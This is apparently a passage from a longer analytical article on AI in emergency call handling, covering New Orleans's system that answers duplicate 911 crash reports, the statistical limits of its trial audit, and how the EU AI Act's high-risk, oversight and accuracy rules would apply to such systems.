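New Orleans lets a machine answer some 911 calls by itself, but its task is much smaller than advising a dispatcher. According to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*, the system answers only when someone calls from within 200 metres of a car crash that the city has already logged. If the caller confirms they are reporting the same crash, the system tells them that the city is already dealing with it and that they can hang up unless they were in the crash or have something to add.

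The system handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash, and officials say it frees about an hour of each dispatcher's day. Most of its errors should do little harm, because another caller has already reported the emergency. The dangerous error is mistaking a different emergency nearby, such as a second crash or a heart attack, for the one already logged.

Officials say they audited every call in the trial phase and that the system processed all of them properly. They did not define "properly" or give the number of calls. Even 3,000 calls without an error would be limited evidence that the system is safe. If one caller in 200 was reporting a second emergency near a logged crash, only 15 calls tested the dangerous case, and the failure rate in such cases could still be as high as about 18 per cent. The city could learn more by staging several hundred test calls of this kind.

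Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, objects that getting a single call wrong could put a life at risk. This is true, but a standard that allowed no such errors would also rule out human dispatchers. The city should compare the harm from the system's errors with the harm from earlier delays, when callers with urgent emergencies waited behind dozens of reports of the same crash. It has an advantage over Seattle because its officials can describe the dangerous error exactly and look for it.

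Two of Lalka's colleagues at Tulane point out that callers are not explicitly told they are speaking to a machine, and that no city or national policy specifically governs AI in emergency response. The city's emergency communications district therefore decides for itself how much failure to accept. One of the general principles in Seattle's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* calls for ongoing, auditable evaluation of a system's accuracy "to the greatest extent possible", but as published it gives no error rate at which the city should stop using a system.

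### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for these systems. The uses it lists as "high-risk" in Annex III include evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities, and triaging emergency patients. Copenhagen's alert and prompts like Seattle's would both appear to fit this description.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which can include medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act as passed in 2024 set a deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities were already using.

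Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not mention the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, which may have been the more serious problem in Copenhagen. A service could let dispatchers overrule any alert, as both Copenhagen and Seattle did, and gain nothing from the system because dispatchers reject correct alerts.

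Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and robustness against errors and attacks. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which accuracy measures they used. The choice of measure matters, since a developer could truthfully describe Copenhagen's model as about 97 per cent accurate without mentioning that most of its alerts were false.

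Other articles address some of what went wrong in Seattle. An organisation that uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must tell those people. Public bodies must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and users must monitor how it works. New Orleans's system could be harder to classify, because Article 6 exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task without a significant risk of harm. Its developer might argue that recognising repeat reports is such a task, while a regulator might reply that deciding whether a 911 caller has a new emergency is not procedural.

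The EU AI Act sets no numerical accuracy threshold for emergency systems. Article 9 requires developers to test against thresholds chosen in advance and to reduce the remaining risk until it is judged acceptable. Developers of emergency-call systems may also carry out the required conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. So before a model reaches the market, the company that sells it largely decides how much failure is acceptable. The service that buys it then has to decide whether that is good enough for its own callers.

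Writing a single number into law has drawbacks. A minimum sensitivity of 95 per cent would have excluded Copenhagen's model even from a call centre whose dispatchers recognised only half of all cardiac arrests. Developers could also meet the minimum by making a model alert so readily that false alarms overwhelmed the staff. A regulator could instead require each service to publish, before it starts using a model, the highest rates of misses and false alerts it will tolerate, the number of cases behind its estimates, and the result that would make it switch the model off. The limits could then differ between a city with spare ambulances and one without, and residents could see whether their service had kept to them.
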